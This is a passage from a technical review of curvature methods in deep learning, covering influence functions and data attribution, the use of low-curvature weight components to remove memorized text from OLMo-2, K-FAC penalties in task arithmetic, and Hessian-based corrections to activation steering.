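Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. In a large network many eigenvalues are close to zero, so a small error along those directions can dominate the score. Some eigenvalues may be exactly zero, in which case the Hessian has no inverse, and some may be negative if training stopped before reaching a minimum.

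The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and add a damping constant λ to every eigenvalue. If two eigenvalues are 100 and 0.001, the undamped inverse multiplies the gradient by 0.01 along the first eigenvector and by 1,000 along the second. With λ = 1, the second factor falls to about 1. If λ is much larger than all the eigenvalues, every direction gets nearly the same factor, and the ranking becomes the same as ranking by the plain gradient dot product.

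Even a damped matrix is too large to invert directly. Iterative methods avoid storing it, but Hong and colleagues note that they often need thousands of steps. K-FAC is faster, but it treats activations and output gradients as independent. Suppose a weight has an activation of 1 and an output gradient of 3 on one example, and 3 and 1 on another. Its gradient is 3 on both, so the average squared gradient is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared activation by the average squared output gradient. Both are 5, so it gets 25. K-FAC would therefore underestimate influence along this direction by a factor of almost three.

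Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along that eigenvector, which is 9 in this example. The correction needs another pass through the training data, and it can't fix eigenvectors that point in the wrong directions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver, which brings the answer closer to the one the full matrix would give.

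### Fragility in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence estimates on image classifiers of different sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on the architecture, the choice of test example and the strength of weight decay.

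Part of the problem may lie in how the estimates are tested. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined the experiments and questioned the validation procedures. Training also starts from random weights and visits the data in a random order, so removing one example from a large dataset may change a prediction less than repeating the training run does. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how the data changes the distribution of outputs over many runs. They also derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming the loss is convex.

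Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave a different reply: the estimates track something other than full retraining. They divided the gap between the two into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The estimate starts from the trained weights, while retraining starts from new random ones and may reach a different minimum.
- **Proximity.** Damping penalizes moving far from the present weights, which retraining does not.
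- **Non-convergence.** The derivation assumes a zero gradient, but training usually stops earlier.
- **Linearization.** The estimate extends a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = −1.
- **Solver error.** The computed inverse is inexact.

Linearization and solver error are mistakes in calculating the answer, while the other three parts change the question. Bae and colleagues call the new target the proximal Bregman response function. For removing example m, it finds the weights that minimize

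(1/N)·Σ_i D_i(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ_s‖² − (1/N)·L_m(θ)

Here θ_s denotes the trained weights, and D_i measures how far the output on example i has moved from its current value. For squared error, D_i is half the squared difference. The formula therefore gives weights that raise the loss on example m while keeping the network's outputs and weights close to what they are now. In the one-weight regression with λ = 0, removing (1, 3) this way gives w = 1.8, the same value as retraining. For a deep network that has not converged, the two methods can give different answers. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence for this new objective, so the formula does not require training to have reached a minimum.

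This explains why an influence estimate can be accurate and still disagree with retraining. But someone who needs to know how a model would behave if certain documents had never been in its training set still needs an influence function that predicts the result of retraining.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) show that a first-order estimate can do so. They differentiate through the entire training run with respect to each example's importance, which requires neither an inverse Hessian nor a model trained to a minimum. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, use the attribution scores to predict each model's output, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means the predicted order is perfect. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports 0.96 for MAGIC on a model with 86 million weights.

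This suggests that linear extrapolation is not the main reason ordinary influence functions fail. However, MAGIC fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so it predicts one particular training run. Training also has to be smooth enough to differentiate. In the 86-million-weight model, setting one constant in the optimizer to zero gave unusable scores, and setting it to 0.0001 stopped the model from learning arithmetic. MAGIC is also hard to use on many test examples, because each one needs its own derivative through training.

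### Language models with up to 52 billion weights

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They applied it to four pretrained language models, with 810 million to 52 billion weights, and looked for the training sequences that most influenced chosen responses. In each layer they set the damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue.

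Grosse and colleagues' main finding was that influence became more abstract as models grew. They read the highest-ranked training sequences and found that in smaller models these tended to share words with the query, while in larger models they were more often related to it by theme. They were unsure how far this applied to the AI assistant that had written many of the responses, because that model was larger than any of the four they studied.

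They validated the scores by correlating them with the proximal Bregman response function. This tests how accurately EK-FAC approximates its intended target, but not whether the chosen sequences would matter if the model were retrained. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in estimating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and a weak link between changes in a model's weights and in its behaviour.

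### Retraining without the chosen examples

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate Hessian gives better influence scores, using small digit classifiers trained on 1,617 images. They retrained the classifiers about 5,000 times in each setting to calculate linear datamodeling scores. The full Hessian usually scored highest, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

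The approximation that lowered the score most depended on how long the network had trained. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 72 per cent of the fall in score from the full Hessian to K-FAC. After 1,000 epochs, that replacement caused only 5 per cent of the fall, while ignoring interactions between layers caused 47 per cent and using K-FAC's eigenvalues instead of EK-FAC's caused 39 per cent. The comparison leaves out the plain gradient dot product, which uses no curvature, so it shows that more accurate curvature improves the score but not that approximate curvature is better than none.

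Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million weights, on about 1.56 million examples made from encyclopedia sentences, then chose 50 facts the model had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 training examples it ranked as most important for those facts and fine-tuned the original model again. On average, models retrained on all the data answered 86 per cent of the 50 questions about these facts correctly. A larger fall from this accuracy means the method was better at finding examples the model depended on.

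Besides EK-FAC and the gradient dot product, they tested TRAK and BM25. TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to a few thousand numbers. It then applies an inverse Gauss-Newton matrix in this smaller space, so it also corrects for curvature. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors.

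| Examples chosen by | Usual score | Log-odds score | Fact-stating examples removed (usual score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 7 ± 3 | 22 ± 3 | 8% |
| TRAK | 8 ± 2 | 40 ± 4 | 13% |
| EK-FAC | 30 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 | 17% |
| BM25 | 15 ± 5 | not applicable | 76% |
| Labels marking which examples state the fact | 9 ± 3 | not applicable | 100% |

EK-FAC and the dot product use the same gradients, so the 23-point gap comes from the inverse Hessian. Yu and colleagues tuned EK-FAC's damping on 200 other facts, while the dot product had nothing to tune, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. Some of EK-FAC's effect was not specific to the tested facts, since removing the examples it selected also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 11 points, compared with 3 for the dot product. Subtracting these falls still leaves EK-FAC 15 points ahead.

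The "log-odds" column uses a different loss to calculate the training gradients. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss contains a factor of 1 − p. A token predicted with 99 per cent confidence therefore contributes a hundredth as much as it would without this factor, even if it states the fact. This is the same saturation that affects saliency maps. Yu and colleagues remove the factor by differentiating −log(p/(1 − p)) instead. TRAK already calculates log-odds gradients but then multiplies them by a similar factor, so Yu and colleagues omit that step.

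This change improved TRAK by 32 points, more than the inverse Hessian improved the dot product. The change also raised the dot product to 22 and EK-FAC to 44, so curvature still doubled the effect. TRAK came close to EK-FAC even though Yu and colleagues used one trained model for it, while its inventors recommend averaging over several.

Some evidence also suggests a smaller benefit from curvature. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites fine-tuning experiments by Jaburi and colleagues in which scores without curvature correction often performed as well as EK-FAC. *Concept Influence* (2026) scores training data using directions in a model's activations that represent a trait such as "evil". Filtering the data with these scores and retraining changed the trait more predictably than filtering with ordinary influence functions. A simpler version, which projects activations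 onto the direction, outperformed influence functions when the fine-tuning data resembled the test. An accurate inverse Hessian may therefore matter less than measuring the right behaviour.

### Finding the text that states a fact

Removing every example labelled as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25 found 76 per cent of those examples, yet removing the examples it chose lowered accuracy half as much as removing those EK-FAC chose. The model evidently learned much of what it needed from other texts, including ones that showed the general pattern of the answers. A search method can therefore be very good at finding the texts that state a fact but poor at predicting how the model would change if it were retrained without them.

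Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark in which the source of each fact is known. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented functions that each return a constant value, or about invented rules for sorting objects. They then measured recall, which is the share of the N documents teaching a fact that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. One version added decoys, short lines that copied the format of the question but described a different function. Embedding similarity compares the model's internal representations of the query and the document.

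| Method | Functions | Functions with decoys | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
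| Dot product, log-odds, top 10 tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top 10 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The bottom two rows use the log-odds gradients and average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that irrelevant tokens don't dilute the score. With these changes, the plain dot product recovers almost all the function documents, and the inverse Hessian doesn't improve on it. Much of the apparent need for the inverse Hessian on the easier tasks came from a poor choice of loss. On the harder sorting rules, the inverse Hessian still improves recall from 0.31 to 0.55.

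The two TRAK rows show that compressing gradients too much can worsen TRAK's results. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that using too few random projections can prevent TRAK from reliably identifying influential examples.

BM25 does so well because each function has a unique name and each rule has distinctive words. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the answers in their training data to break this word overlap. The attribution methods then consistently beat both BM25 and embedding similarity.

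Sindlinger and colleagues tested grammar as well as facts. They trained one model from scratch on all the text and another on the same text without the sentences containing a particular construction. For example, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" in negative contexts lowered accuracy on that construction from 86 to 54 per cent, where guessing gives 50. They then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction.

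K-FAC was the best of the three gradient methods on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar, which corrects for curvature in a different way, was best on facts, and gradient cosine similarity was consistently the weakest. All three used compressed gradients scaled to the same length, so the weaker results for cosine similarity are further evidence that correcting for curvature helps. Unlike Hong and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. BM25 was perfect on reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and matched the best gradient method on one other construction, but did worse on the rest and on facts. The comparison on facts put BM25 at a disadvantage, because ranking sentences by the difference between a correct and an incorrect statement meant it could search only for the answer.

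Even the best scoring methods often gave high ranks to sentences without the target property. For the Wikipedia model, only 19 per cent of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for a fact named both of the things the fact connected, while 66 per cent named just one. Sentences that didn't name both may still have helped the model to learn the fact. Filtering out the sentences that supported the tested facts lowered accuracy on those facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, so much of what the model needed was probably spread across the remaining text.

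### Compute

Yu and colleagues recorded how long each group of methods took to score 5,000 documents for 200 queries on one A100 graphics processor:

| Methods | Time |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradient dot product and gradient cosine similarity | 39 hours |
| Four methods using layer-by-layer compression, including TrackStar | 6.6 hours |
| TRAK | 2.7 hours |
| Embedding similarity | 7 minutes |
| BM25, on an ordinary processor | 6 seconds |

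The 39 hours cover three methods, two losses and separate scores for every token, so EK-FAC alone would take less. In a run with 2,500 documents, estimating and applying the curvature took roughly a quarter of the time. Most of the rest was spent calculating a full gradient for every document and comparing it with the queries, which the plain dot product also requires. The inverse Hessian therefore adds comparatively little computation for anyone already using full gradients. Compressing the gradients saves far more computation than leaving out the inverse Hessian, but may reduce accuracy.

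## Splitting weights by curvature to separate memorization from reasoning

Language models can recite some passages of their training text word for word, which raises copyright and privacy problems. Influence functions could help trace a recited passage to its source, but only one passage at a time. In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried to remove memorized text in bulk. They split weight matrices into components, ranked them by curvature and deleted those with the least. The edited models recited far less, but were also worse at arithmetic and recalling facts.

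### Rewriting a matrix in K-FAC's eigenvectors

K-FAC approximates the curvature of one weight matrix W from two smaller matrices, the activation covariance A and the gradient covariance G. Merullo and colleagues measured both on about 20 million tokens of OLMo-2's training text. OLMo-2 is a family of language models with public training data. They drew the labels from the model's own predictions, so K-FAC here approximates the true Fisher matrix rather than the empirical one.

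Each eigenvector v_j of A is a combination of the layer's inputs, and its eigenvalue μ_j is the average squared activation along that combination. Each eigenvector u_i of G is a combination of the layer's outputs, and its eigenvalue λ_i measures how strongly the loss responds to changes along it. Pairing the two gives a component u_i·v_jᵀ, a matrix of the same shape as W. The amount of this component in W is

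C_ij = u_i·W·v_j

and adding up C_ij·u_i·v_jᵀ over all pairs gives back W exactly. According to K-FAC, the loss has curvature λ_i·μ_j along the component. The edit sorts the components by this product, keeps them from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the other coefficients to zero.

Suppose a layer has two inputs that usually rise and fall together, so A has 2 on its diagonal and 1 off it. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Let G have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The four components of W then have curvatures 12, 4, 3 and 1, so keeping 95 per cent of the total curvature removes only the last component. If the second row of W is (2, 0), this removal changes it to (1, 1). The second output is still 2 for the common input (1, 1), but it falls from 2 to 0 for the rare input (1, −1).

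The edit is a form of pruning that zeroes coefficients C_ij rather than individual weights. It ranks components by λ_i·μ_j alone, ignoring the size of their coefficients. The Optimal Brain Damage score in this basis would be ½·λ_i·μ_j·C_ij², which estimates how much the loss rises when a component is deleted. Without the C_ij² term, the ranking can delete a component with a large coefficient if the data seldom uses it. That would be a mistake if the only aim were to preserve the average loss, but it suits a search for weights that serve a few particular passages.

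### Sharp on one passage, flat on average

Earlier research associates memorization with high curvature. If a model depends on an exact pattern of weights to reproduce one example, a small change to those weights should sharply raise the loss on that example. Merullo and colleagues delete components with low curvature to remove memorization, which seems to be the opposite of what the earlier research implies.

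The difference comes from averaging. Suppose each of 1,000 memorized passages has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction in weight space and none along the others' private directions, and that all the passages also use one shared direction with a curvature of 1. Averaged over all the passages, each private direction has a curvature of 0.1, while the shared direction still has a curvature of 1. Averaging dilutes the curvature in the private directions. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling out, but the Fisher matrix has no negative curvature to cancel the positive curvature.

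The evidence that single examples are sharp comes from earlier studies, some of which measured curvature with respect to the inputs rather than the weights. Confidence could also explain the flatness seen for text that a model has memorized perfectly. The Fisher matrix shrinks as a prediction approaches certainty, so a passage the model reproduces with near-total confidence adds little curvature even along its own direction. Measuring the curvature of individual passages in OLMo-2 would show how much of the flatness comes from dilution and how much from confidence.

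Activations broadly support this separation. Merullo and colleagues compared memorized passages with ordinary text at the input to the feed-forward part of layer 22 in the 7B model. Activations were 23 per cent stronger on memorized text along the flattest half of the directions, and 26 per cent stronger on ordinary text along the most curved tenth. In the bands between, the difference shifted toward ordinary text as curvature increased.

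### Removing recitation from OLMo-2

To find memorized text, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens from a training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They collected 1,000 such passages for the 7B model, using half to choose settings and half for testing. A second test used 512 famous quotations that the model could complete and that had played no part in choosing the settings.

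They compared the curvature edit with two alternatives. Balanced Subnet trains a mask over individual weights to raise the loss on known memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. The other uses the singular value decomposition, which also writes a matrix as a sum of simple components but ranks them by size and needs no data. It is the counterpart of magnitude pruning, so comparing against it is the more direct test of whether curvature helps.

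The table shows the percentage of passages that each model still recited. "Nearly exact" allows up to a quarter of the tokens to differ. The perplexity is for ordinary text.

| Model and edit | Training text, exact | Quotations, exact | Quotations, nearly exact | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 19.04 |
| 7B, trained mask | 6.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 23.59 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 22.49 |
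| 7B, curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 23.8 | 22.84 |
| 1B, original | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 23.19 |
| 1B, trained mask | 3.0 | 57.0 | 66.0 | 25.41 |
| 1B, singular values | 3.2 | 39.6 | 48.5 | 26.94 |
| 1B, curvature | 2.8 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.53 |

Both decompositions transferred to the quotations much better than the trained mask, which had learned to suppress particular passages. The mask also made the model produce nonsense on memorized text, often a single repeated word. However, the mask preserved the model's ranking of likely next tokens on ordinary text better than either decomposition.

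On the 7B model, curvature has little advantage over singular values. The two edits differ by only about seven of the 512 quotations in exact recitation, and the singular value edit has lower perplexity. The curvature edit does better on nearly exact recitation of the quotations but slightly worse on nearly exact recitation of the training text. On the 1B model, the curvature edit has a clear lead of 12 points and slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues also claim that the curvature edit has lower perplexity than the trained mask, but this is true only for the 7B model.

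Even the 1B result doesn't establish that ranking by curvature made the difference. On the 7B model, the best curvature edit changed two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 and kept 60 per cent of their curvature, while the best singular value edit changed layer 21. Each method was tuned separately, which is a fair way to compare finished methods, but testing the ranking itself would require both edits to change the same matrices and remove the same number of components.

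The edit also depends partly on labels. Computing A and G and ranking the components requires no list of memorized passages, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose among the many combinations of layers and thresholds they tried. They acknowledge this and hope that a better understanding will let people choose the layers without labels. Someone applying the method to a model with secret training data would first have to find some text the model had memorized.

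The edit also doesn't erase the memorized text completely. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, as it did for the other two methods. The researchers expect that further training could bring back some of the memorized text.

### Mislabelled photographs

Merullo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a vision transformer with 86 million weights. They trained it on ImageNet after giving random labels to 10 per cent of the photographs. The network could learn those labels only by memorizing them. If an edit removes the memorization and leaves general recognition intact, the network should label the mislabelled photographs correctly.

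In this test the two decompositions edited the same layers, the first and the last. The figures are percentages.

| Edit | Gives the memorized wrong label | Gives the true label | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| Singular values | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| Curvature | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

Both edits removed the same amount of memorization, but the curvature edit recovered 7.6 points more of the true labels and improved accuracy on new photographs by 4.7 points. This is the best evidence that curvature separates memorization from general ability better than component size does. Random labels are an extreme case, though, because they are unrelated to anything else the network learns, whereas much of what a language model memorizes is also useful knowledge.

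Stronger weight decay during training usually increased the separation, making activations on memorized and ordinary photographs differ more between the sharp and flat components.

### Arithmetic, facts and logic after the edit

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7B language model on standard benchmarks. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers. PopQA and TriviaQA consist of factual questions, and one version of TriviaQA also gives the model a relevant article.

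| Benchmark | Original | Curvature edit | Trained mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA, with an article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |
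| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |

The edited model kept 66 to 74 per cent of its original score on mathematics, 74 to 86 per cent on facts from memory, 93 to 99 per cent on questions with a source supplied, and 95 to 106 per cent on the logic tasks that Merullo and colleagues highlight. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, it set out the same steps as the original model but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The effect on factual recall depended on the kind of fact. Accuracy on who runs which company, one of the rarer kinds in the test, fell by 78 per cent relative to the original, while accuracy on the largest city in each country hardly changed.

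"Reasoning" is too broad a name for the abilities that survived the edit. BigBench-Hard is a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. The edited model did better on five of them, the same on four and worse on 18. Most of the changes were small, but it lost 8.4 points on following directions and 22.8 on counting objects, which also involve keeping track of numbers. The 4.8-point gain on Boolean expressions is one of the largest among many tasks, so part of it may be chance.

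The losses in arithmetic seem specific to the curvature edit. The trained mask raised perplexity slightly more but hardly affected multistep arithmetic, so general damage to the model doesn't fully explain the losses. However, the benchmark tables don't include the singular value edit. If that edit caused the same pattern of losses, the cause might be changing the late feed-forward layers, which both edits do, regardless of how the components within them are ranked.

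Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the arithmetic result. The model may have memorized many individual sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that ordinary text rarely uses. In both cases, the weights involved would have low curvature when averaged over general text. The edit therefore can't show that arithmetic in these models is a kind of memorization.

The results show why low curvature is a poor definition of unimportance. The edit raised perplexity by 20 per cent but lowered the model's GSM8K score by a third and its PopQA score by a quarter. Curvature measured on general text estimates how much a component matters to that text, and few of its tokens depend on adding numbers or naming a company's chief executive. Pruned models have the same problem. BEST raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity only modestly but removed most of its ability on GSM8K. A simple test would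 be to measure A and G on arithmetic problems. If the deleted components had high curvature there, the edit would be separating common uses of the weights from rare ones, some of which are valuable.

### Flat directions from symmetry

A direction can also be flat because moving along it doesn't change the network's function. In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) argue that this is the main reason trained networks have so many Hessian eigenvalues close to zero. Such directions could not contain memorized text, so their account seems to conflict with Merullo and colleagues' account.

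A network that outputs w_1·w_2 gives the same output if w_1 is multiplied by any nonzero number and w_2 is divided by the same number. If both weights are 1 and the correct output is 1, the Hessian of half the squared error has 1 in every entry. Its eigenvalue is 2 along (1, 1) and zero along (1, −1), which is the flat direction created by this rescaling. In a larger network without nonlinearities, inserting any invertible matrix between two layers and its inverse straight after it also leaves the output unchanged. Each independent way of doing this adds another flat direction.

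ReLU breaks most of these symmetries, but only weakly. Kühn and Rosenow defined a family of networks that changes gradually from linear to ReLU as a number ε goes from 0 to 1. In a two-layer example, the eigenvalues that began at zero grew roughly as ε² and stayed small, and their eigenvectors remained almost entirely within the linear network's flat directions.

They also trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, where it reached 53 per cent accuracy. A linear version of this network, with rescaled inputs, should have only 900 sharply curved directions. Apart from nine outliers, the ReLU network's 900 sharpest directions had almost no overlap with the linear network's flat ones. This is informative because the flat directions make up 99.8 per cent of the space, so even a random vector would lie almost entirely within them.

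The conflict with Merullo and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a symmetry changes two layers together. In the two-weight example, raising w_1 while lowering w_2 to match leaves the loss unchanged. But the curvature along w_1 alone is 1, and deleting w_1 raises the loss by ½. K-FAC treats each matrix separately, so it misses flat directions that require a matching change in another matrix. A component of a single matrix has low curvature in K-FAC only if activations rarely vary along v_j or the loss barely responds to changes along u_i.

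Kühn and Rosenow's account also includes this kind of flatness. Of the 409,980 flat directions in their linear comparison, 383,232 come from symmetries and the other 26,748 from inputs that hardly vary. The components that Merullo and colleagues deleted are more like the smaller group. Deleting them also changed what the model could do, whereas moving along an exact symmetry never does. Symmetry may therefore explain little about this edit, even if it explains most of the flatness in the full Hessian. Kühn and Rosenow expect their account to extend to the fully connected parts of transformers, but their experiments cover only small fully connected and convolutional networks.

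### Curvature measured on chosen data

If curvature depends on the data, comparing two sets of data should help to locate a particular piece of knowledge. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, do this with activations alone. Let Σ⁺ be the activation covariance on examples of the concept to remove, and Σ⁻ the covariance on everything else, both without dividing by the number of examples. The part of W that they assign to the concept is

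W⁺ = W·Σ⁺·(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹

with a pseudoinverse if the sum has no ordinary inverse. They then subtract a multiple of W⁺ from W. If the concept supplies 9 of the 10 units of squared activation along some direction, the formula assigns 90 per cent of the layer's response along that direction to the concept. If it supplies 1 unit in 100, the formula assigns 1 per cent.

Kwon and colleagues derive the formula from criteria that neuroscientists use to identify a memory trace, and show that it also follows from K-FAC if G is a multiple of the identity matrix. SparseGPT and Wanda also treat G this way when they preserve a layer's outputs. Unlike the Goodfire edit, the method needs examples of the concept, but it doesn't have to assume that memorized material is flat on average.

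They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The method scored 0.82 overall, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for two other methods that calculate the edit directly. It also left less exact memorization than any of the methods that retrain the model to forget. But several of those retraining methods scored higher overall, and the best of them scored 0.95 on the benchmark's privacy measure, compared with 0.65 for the edit. The retraining methods also used about 30 times as much computation as the edit.

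These results show that activation covariance can be enough for an effective edit, at least when examples of the target are available. They don't show that the model stores the concept in W⁺. The formula weakens a layer's response to the activations that the concept typically produces, which would impair the model on those inputs even if the knowledge were stored elsewhere. A useful ablation of the Goodfire edit would replace G with the identity and measure how much of the separation between memorization and other abilities remains.

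Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, use curvature during training instead. Fine-tuning a model on a task changes its weights by some vector τ. Adding the vectors for several tasks to the original weights can produce one model that does them all, but the changes often interfere. While training on one task, Porrello and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to

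τ·F·τ

where F is a Gauss-Newton matrix measured on the other tasks and approximated with K-FAC. The penalty is small if τ lies along directions that are flat for those tasks. Only the K-FAC matrices have to be shared, so nobody needs the other tasks' data.

They combined eight image classification tasks in this way, using CLIP, a family of pretrained image models. They trained a linear approximation of each network. For these approximations, the exact version of the penalty measures the interference precisely. The table shows the average percentage accuracy after simply adding the eight vectors.

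| Training | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 76.7 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Diagonal curvature only | 80.1 | 82.9 | 87.9 |
| K-FAC | 85.8 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
| Penalty using the other tasks' data | 85.0 | 88.2 | 90.9 |
| A separate model for each task | 90.9 | 92.4 | 93.8 |

K-FAC matched the penalty that used the other tasks' data and clearly beat the diagonal approximation, so interactions between weights matter here, as they did in WoodFisher. On six language tasks, K-FAC had a smaller advantage over no penalty, scoring 78.7 per cent compared with 76.9 per cent, while the method with access to the data reached 81.3 per cent.

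Subtracting a task's vector should remove the network's ability to do that task. On ViT-B/16, subtraction after training with the penalty lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 55.4 to 3.4 per cent, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell only from 68.3 to 66.4 per cent. Without the penalty, accuracy after subtraction was 8.3 per cent on the target tasks and 65.5 per cent on ImageNet. Each vector trained with the penalty also had little effect on the network's outputs for images from other tasks.

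So a direction that is flat for seven tasks can hold almost everything a model needs for an eighth. This strongly supports reading low curvature as "rarely used by this data". It supports the claim about memorization less strongly, because Porrello and colleagues trained the network to put each task in such directions, whereas Merullo and colleagues argue that ordinary training puts memorized text there.

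### Sharp directions in activation steering

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) found that sharp directions were the harmful ones in activation steering. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, usually the average difference between activations on examples with and without the desired behaviour. On many inputs, this vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

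They calculated the Hessian of a loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss was the negative log-probability of a first word typical of the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The vector has only about 4,000 entries, so estimating the leading eigenvectors took about 40 seconds per layer. They then subtracted the part of the steering vector along the 15 sharpest directions, which was usually 1 to 5 per cent of its squared length.

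The corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 combinations of model, layer and behaviour tested by generating full responses. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the original vector was meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests but lowered the refusal rate from 78 per cent to between 36 and 44 per cent, depending on the layer. The corrected vector raised it to between 88 and 98 per cent. The corrected vectors also disturb the model's predictions less overall, so some of the improvement might come from gentler steering. That can't fully explain the refusal result, because the corrected vector raised the rate above the 78 per cent measured without steering.

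This is consistent with the Goodfire results, in which the sharp components support general abilities, because both edits avoid changing the model along its sharp directions. Merullo and colleagues delete weights only where the loss is flat, and Azizi and colleagues remove the part of an added vector that would move the model where the loss is sharp. Porrello and colleagues likewise penalize changes along directions that are sharp for other tasks. Curvature indicates where a change will have a large effect, but tests of what the model can still do are needed to show whether a sharp direction supports reasoning or a flat one holds memorized text.

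Azizi and colleagues also compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 along which activations vary most. The two sets overlapped about as little as two random sets would. In K-FAC's terms, their Hessian resembles the gradient covariance G, while the variation in activations corresponds to A. If the overlap is just as small in the layers that Merullo and colleagues edited, then G contains information that activations alone don't provide, and replacing G with the identity would change which components the edit deletes.
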